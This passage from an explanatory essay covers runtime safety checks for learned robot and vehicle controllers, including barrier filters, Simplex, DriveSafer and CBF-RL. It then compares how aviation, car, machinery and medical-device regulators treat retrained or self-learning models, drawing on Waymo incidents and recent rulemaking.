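The filter also responds too gently. If the network keeps proposing $-1$ and the sensor error stays the same, the car hits the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s (18 km/h). Full braking from the start would have reduced the impact speed to 3.2 m/s (11 km/h).

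If engineers know that the sensor is never off by more than 3 metres, they can subtract 3 metres from every reading. The car then brakes earlier and usually stops further from obstacles than it needs to. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to machines that move somewhat differently than their equations predict, for example because the brakes are weaker than assumed. The margin can also vary. Nguyen and colleagues describe a filter for robots working beside people that predicts where a person's hand will go and keeps the robot further away when the prediction is uncertain.

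None of these margins helps if the software doesn't detect the obstacle. A filter that gets its list of pedestrians from the same camera network as the driving policy will miss whoever that network misses. Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the filter its own sensor. Lidar can measure the distance to an object without a network having to recognise it, but a filter that brakes for every lidar reflection may also brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag.

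### What developers have reported

Waymo checks the trajectories its learned driving model generates with what it calls a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer". The model's structured data, such as object positions and road layout, make this possible. Waymo does not say which conditions a trajectory must meet, whether people wrote them as rules, what the car does when a trajectory fails, or how often that happens. The layer may not be fully independent, because the network that generates the trajectories in Waymo's foundation model also produces signals for validating them.

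The cars that drove past stopped school buses presumably had this layer. A check for collisions alone would probably have accepted their trajectories. Outsiders can't tell whether the layer had no rule about school buses or had one that didn't work.

In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) started with DiffusionDrive, a learned research planner that generates a four-second trajectory from camera and lidar data. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. In 653 of 12,146 scenes, the planner's trajectory failed catastrophically: the car hit another road user, left the drivable area or went in a very different direction from the one intended.

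Researchers retrained the planner with penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. They also added a check that runs during driving. The software makes altered copies of the planner's first choice, changing the heading or speed by 5 per cent or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all the candidates for safety and follows the one that scores best.

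Catastrophic failures fell by 48 per cent, to 340. Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from keeping the car on the road, since failures to do so fell from 448 to 154. The score for avoiding collisions hardly changed, from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. A likely reason is that the software can look up the edge of the road on a map, provided it has the car's position to within a fraction of a lane, but has to rely on a network's predictions of where other road users will go when it checks for collisions.

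Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of the new training and the check, so the check's own contribution is unknown. Unlike Simplex, the check has no verified backup. If all the candidate trajectories are dangerous, the car follows the least dangerous one. DriveSafer still failed in 2.8 per cent of the scenes.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used barrier functions mainly during training. In simulation, a filter corrected unsafe actions before they took effect, and the reward penalised the policy for proposing them. They first tested this on a simple task in which a simulated robot crosses a flat area with obstacles to reach a goal. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which the robot reached the goal.

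| Used in training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than a policy that had never had one, apparently because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Developers who train a network behind a runtime check should therefore test what happens when the check fails, because a good record with both running is weak evidence of how the network behaves alone.

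Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with both methods and ran it without a filter. For avoiding obstacles, $h$ was the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, and for climbing stairs it was the distance between the swinging foot and the next step. The real robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have taken it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high. Under a policy trained without barrier functions, the robot's feet caught on steps of that height.

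The researchers left out the runtime filter because a humanoid has limited computing power and only noisy estimates of its own position and movement. Without the filter, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. In the simple task, removing it raised even the best policy's failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. That rate might be acceptable if failure means bumping into furniture, but not if the robot works beside people.

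### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a reasonable backup for a car on a quiet street, but on a motorway it can cause a crash. A driver approaching from behind at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop, and may not be able to see that far around a bend.

A stopped car can also endanger people far away by blocking emergency crews. In July 2026, NHTSA told the industry that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones, according to Carrier Management (2026), and the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency". These cars may have stopped for reasons unrelated to runtime checks, but a car stopped by such a check would block the road in the same way. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The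 Waymos Won’t Move’* describes two Waymo cars that stood at a traffic light for 50 minutes.

Engineers can respond to false alarms by giving the car a better backup, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, and by letting the learned controller take over again once the danger has passed. They can also make the check less sensitive, but then it will miss more real dangers. Uber had this trade-off in mind when it added a one-second delay before emergency braking.

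A walking humanoid can't simply stop. If the software freezes the legs of the humanoid in the earlier walking example when its centre of mass is at rest 10 centimetres in front of its foot, then by the same equation the centre of mass will be half a metre in front after about 0.7 seconds, and the robot will be falling. The robot may need another step or two to reach a safe standing position, and the controller that takes those steps may itself be a neural network. A neural network backup would conflict with the original idea of Simplex, in which the backup is simple enough to verify.

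One way around the problem is Black-Box Simplex, which needs no advance proof that the backup is safe. Another is to leave some of the walking to conventional software. Nguyen and colleagues describe a G1 in which a physics-based planner chose where to put the feet, and learned components adjusted the footholds and carried out the steps. The robot crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide 20 times without falling, but 20 crossings are too few to show that it would rarely fall.

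SafeFall, a protective controller for humanoid robots, takes over when a small neural network predicts that a fall is unavoidable. It delays the impact, spreads the force and protects the robot's vulnerable parts. This limits damage to the robot, but protecting a child standing next to it would require a controller that also considers where the robot lands.

### Hazards that no rule covers

A runtime check can only enforce conditions that someone has thought of. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, despite restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents in May. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid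 "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site.

The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. If there was enough free road beside the patrol car, a check on distances would have found nothing wrong. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that human drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually stay behind the police car. He sees driving as partly a social activity, in which people improvise and others go along. Waymo's recall of 20 November covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

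Engineers can write a new rule after each incident, but the rules may conflict, and the next police officer may improvise something the rules don't cover. They can instead train a network to notice unusual scenes, as Waymo does with its vision-language model, but the check then depends on learned perception again.

A blunter method is to restrict where the robot works. A car can obey a ban on freeways using only a map and its own position, without having to recognise cones, closures or patrol cars. Waymo also paused its freeway service outside California. Such a ban protects people from freeway hazards that nobody has listed, but passengers lose the service, and the car may still meet a police officer directing traffic on a city street.

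### Human supervisors

Companies often rely on a person to step in when the software makes a mistake. In the braking example, the car has 2 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.2 seconds. A supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to notice the problem and brake would have to start reacting 25 metres from the obstacle. Nothing looks wrong at that distance, since even the barrier filter would accept gentle braking until the gap was down to 18 metres.

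The operator of the Uber car and the captain of the Lion Air flight had more time than that and still reacted too late. Asking people to pay more attention is unlikely to solve this, because long periods without a fault make it hard to stay alert.

People are more useful for slow decisions, such as whether a road is closed, if the car can wait safely for the answer. Driverless taxi companies employ remote assistants for this. Markey (2026), a US senator, investigated the practice and found that the companies' policies, standards and required qualifications vary widely. He asked NHTSA to look into it.

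A runtime check can cover commands from people as well as from a network. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. No one can verify what a patient in pain will do, so the pump has to stay safe however often they press the button. A rule that keeps a car waiting until a school bus folds in its stop arm would guard against a remote assistant's wrong answer, like the one in Austin. But someone needs the authority to override the check, or a car that mistakes a parked lorry for a school bus may never move.

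## What regulators require of machines whose behaviour can change

Waymo's own managers decide when its cars get new software. In aviation, medicine and much of the car industry outside the US, an authority must approve a product before people use it. Regulators then have to decide whether that approval still holds after a network is retrained, and whether a machine may train itself at all.

### Aircraft: "learned" and "learning" AI

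The FAA released the first version of its AI roadmap in the summer of 2024 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). In it, the FAA calls AI "learned" if it stays fixed in use. Developers train it beforehand and show that the finished version is safe. They may record data in service and retrain on it, but every new version needs its own assurance, which limits how often they can update.

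"Learning" AI keeps changing while the aircraft is in operation. Nobody can examine each version, so the evidence has to be about the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic. It warns that such a system may pick up inaccurate information or adapt in a way that makes it less safe. It thinks new regulations may be necessary, for example to require constant monitoring or repeated certification.

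The distinction is clear for a network that trains itself in flight, but less clear for other kinds of on-board adaptation. The FAA describes learning AI as an algorithm that "adapts in the operational environment". This could include a robot with frozen weights and a growing bank of recorded runs, even though its algorithm never changes.

Even learned AI doesn't fit the FAA's usual methods. Engineers can't trace requirements through a neural network as they can through written code. They also normally list the ways a part can fail and work out the effects, but they may not be able to identify how a network will fail. The FAA suggests extensively stress-testing the network, the system around it and the whole aircraft. It also wants companies to gain experience on small drones and on functions whose failure would have only minor effects.

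EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has set more specific limits. In its 2024 guidance, EASA ties them to the assurance level of a component, which depends on how bad a failure could be:

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual assurance level | Network trained on labelled examples | Network trained on unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Not accepted at first | Not accepted at first |
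| Hazardous | B | Not accepted at first | Not accepted at first |
| Major | C | Accepted | Not accepted at first |
| Minor | D | Accepted | Accepted |

These limits reduce the harm an undiscovered fault can do, but they depend on rating the severity of a failure correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major". A network trained on labelled examples to do the same job could therefore have fallen within EASA's limit, though the FAA's suggestion to begin with minor functions would have excluded it.

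EASA also wants developers to define a network's operating conditions as a list of parameters with permitted ranges, and to show that the training and test data represent those conditions. This is much better than an unspecified collection of flights, but the data can't cover every combination of parameter values.

### Reinforcement learning is not learning in flight

EASA published a formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that it does not currently permit online learning during operations in certified environments. Developers must train offline, introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change, and monitor it in service for deviations.

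The proposal is not yet binding. It sets out a general framework, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September.

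On 3 June 2026 the agency also released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the 2024 guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. It accepted comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a controller in simulation, then freeze it and submit it for approval, so including the method in the guidance does not imply that aircraft may learn in service. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention learning in operation, so the agency's clearest position is still the restriction in the November 2025 proposal.

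The draft relaxes other limits. According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step if an AI system makes operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. EASA's 2024 guidance had ruled out reductions for AI components. The draft also allows developers to collect evidence from "shadow operations", which sound much like shadow mode in cars.

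Industry standards are at a similar stage. The Air Current reports that the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a joint American and European standard for certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) lists June 2026 as the committee's target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a target date of 30 June 2027 for a separate report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning. A company that wants to certify a learned flight controller today must therefore agree much of the method with the regulator case by case.

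### Cars: UN Regulation No. 185

Many countries, including Japan, the UK and the EU's members, approve types of vehicle before manufacturers can sell them, and they base much of this approval on shared UN regulations. In the US, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes later if it finds a defect.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems, and a parallel text for countries such as the US. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month later. That seems early for the regulation itself, because governments normally have six months to object to a new one.

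The manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Three requirements bear most directly on behaviour that changes:

- A safety management system, which auditors inspect, has to cover the product's whole life. For a school-bus fault, this means that someone must be responsible for investigating reports and deciding whether to stop a release.
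- In a safety case, the manufacturer sets out its argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads. If a new version behaves differently around buses, part of that evidence may no longer apply.
- After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor how the cars perform and report to the authorities.

Monitoring works better if it doesn't have to wait for crashes. A paper submitted by the European Commission in October 2026, and summarised in the database GlobalAutoRegs, reports a test of possible warning signs on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the gap to the vehicle ahead, a random crash looked more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883). But a car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus may have no vehicle ahead of it, so regulators would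 also need indicators of whether cars obey traffic law.

The regulation still has gaps. The UK has pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment, and some assessments have no matching requirement. In another paper, the UK raises possible rules for remote assistance, including what a car should do when expected help doesn't arrive. Such a rule alone would not have prevented the Austin incident, in which the car received incorrect help.

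### When an update needs a new approval

Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates. A manufacturer must have a certified process for managing them and record which software version each approved function uses. Before an update, it must assess whether the change affects anything the authority approved and, if so, apply to extend the approval. The car must check that the update is genuine and, if installation fails, return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

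This assessment is much less reliable for a retrained network than for written code, because engineers can't list what the change affects. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, recommends that AI updates not "significantly modify certified functions" without renewed certification. The word "significantly" is hard to apply to a rare fault. If Waymo had needed approval under these rules for its August 2025 release, it would have been safest to treat the new prediction method as affecting the entire planner.

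According to a UN working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated vehicle safety systems do not learn incrementally while in use. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must revalidate, submit for reassessment and install under Regulation No. 156. The paper is not binding, but its description matches what car companies do.

Governments disagree more about how closely an authority should examine each update. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would check how a company handles data, training, testing and changes, and would not have to re-approve each model. A company could then correct a dangerous fault quickly, but it would also largely decide for itself whether to release each update, and a company's own review can miss a fault, as Waymo's did.

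Japan's proposal of 2 October concerns end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan accepts that they can respond flexibly and need less detailed maps, but worries that people can't see how the model reaches a decision, reproduce what it did or find the root cause of an accident. It proposes to identify the problems and discuss whether these systems need their own requirements before amending the rules.

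Reproducibility is the easiest of these problems to solve if the network is frozen and the car has saved what investigators need for a rerun. Finding the cause is harder, because investigators may see which output the network gave without being able to tell which part of its training produced it. Rules specific to end-to-end systems would also need a careful definition of "end-to-end", since Waymo trains its networks end-to-end but divides them into parts with readable outputs between them.

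In the US, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and is taking comments for a year. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and improvements after deployment. Because it is voluntary, it would not require a company to get approval for a retrained model.

### Machinery: what counts as "self-evolving"?

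Manufacturers of most industrial machines in the EU can check for themselves that the machines meet the safety requirements. However, Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. When such a system is built into a larger machine, the body assesses only that system.

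The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, after a correction to the published text moved the date from 14 January. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments on digital documents and technical specifications that would not change the rule on self-evolving behaviour.

EU law allows a machine to learn in use, subject to conditions. The manufacturer must consider hazards from any change in the machine's behaviour that it intends and can foresee. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Safety software must keep records of its decisions for a year. These conditions suit a robot arm in a fenced area better than a household humanoid, whose task and space are much harder to define.

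The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term covers a network that learned its behaviour before sale and does not change afterwards. One example is a network that uses camera images to stop a robot arm when someone comes too close. A narrow reading excludes this network because it no longer evolves, while a broad reading includes it because its behaviour evolved during training.

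The wording favours the narrow reading, because "self-evolving" ordinarily describes something that is still changing. If the legislators had meant to cover every learned model, they could have written only "machine learning". The final text is also narrower than the Commission's 2021 draft, which referred simply to AI systems that ensure safety functions. But this change isn't decisive, because the legislators may only have wanted to exclude AI based on written rules.

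The purpose of the rule supports the broad reading. The legislators justify outside assessment by the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. A frozen network depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. Manufacturers also rarely let a safety component train itself in use, so under the narrow reading the special procedure would apply to almost no products, which seems odd.

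The narrow reading fits the text better, but a manufacturer that relies on it takes a legal risk until a court or official guidance settles the matter. In some cases, the choice of reading makes little difference. Devices that detect people already belong to another category, where manufacturers can assess their own products only if they follow a recognised standard that covers all the relevant requirements. If no such standard covers a learned detector, an independent body has to examine it under either reading.

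The regulation requires this assessment only for "self-evolving" systems that are also "ensuring safety functions". A learned policy that picks up boxes does not need it if a separate speed limit and a light barrier keep people safe. This gives manufacturers a reason to put safety functions in a simple runtime check, separate from the learned policy.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

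The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates robots, including surgical robots. A manufacturer usually has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law allows an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can make those changes without applying each time.

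Guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 divides a manufacturer's plan for changing a model into three parts. The first describes the intended changes, the second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and install the new version, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If a retrained model fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer must not install it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

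A plan for a surgical robot might allow retraining the network that outlines blood vessels on the surgeon's screen, provided it finds at least 95 per cent of vessels in 2,000 test images. The plan could not let the robot begin cutting by itself, because that would change what the device is for. Plans can cover updates that software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals. In principle, the FDA could therefore authorise some on-board learning by approving its limits and tests beforehand.

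Whether a faulty update is caught then depends on the tests in the plan. If an unusual branching artery appears in only two of the 2,000 images, a new version that misses both loses just 0.1 percentage points. It may still pass easily, and the manufacturer can then install it without another FDA review. The FDA can guard against this by requiring a separate standard for unusual anatomy, but someone has to think of it when the plan is written.

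### One retrained model under four sets of rules

Suppose a company retrains a network, and errors on 10,000 test cases fall from 100 to 80. But the new version does something dangerous that the old one did not, in a situation that makes up one case in 50,000. The chance that the test cases include this situation is $1 - e^{-10{,}000/50{,}000}$, or about 18 per cent.

| Rules | Before the new version is used | How the fault could get through |
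|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (FAA and EASA) | Every version needs assurance, and EASA at first excludes the most critical functions | The declared conditions include the situation, but the test data don't |
| Cars (UN) | The manufacturer assesses whether the update affects its approval and, if so, applies to extend it | The manufacturer considers the update a minor improvement |
| Machinery (EU) | An independent body reviews changes that may affect safety, if it had to assess the original system | The manufacturer takes the narrow reading and does its own assessment |
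| Medical devices (US) | The manufacturer runs the tests in its authorised plan | The average result passes, and the plan has no separate test for the situation |

An outside assessor who uses the same 10,000 cases will miss the fault as often as the company does. Outside assessment helps mainly if the assessor brings different cases or asks about situations the company left out. Aviation's limits on critical functions reduce the harm even if everyone misses the fault.

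After release, the dangerous behaviour will appear much sooner in a large fleet than in a specialised device. If 3,000 cars each handle 100 comparable cases a day, it will occur about six times a day. In a surgical system that handles 2,000 cases a day across all its hospitals, it will occur about once every 25 days, and the surgeon may attribute the error to a difficult patient. The UN's monitoring requirement could therefore work well for common types of car, provided the company recognises the events as faults.

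Regulations also affect how long the fault stays in use after someone finds it. If the plan covers the change, the medical manufacturer can retrain the system and install the correction as soon as it passes the authorised tests. An aircraft manufacturer has to assure the corrected version like any other, and may have to restrict or ground the aircraft in the meantime. The FAA's review of the rewritten MCAS control rules took more than 18 months, even though engineers could read every line.
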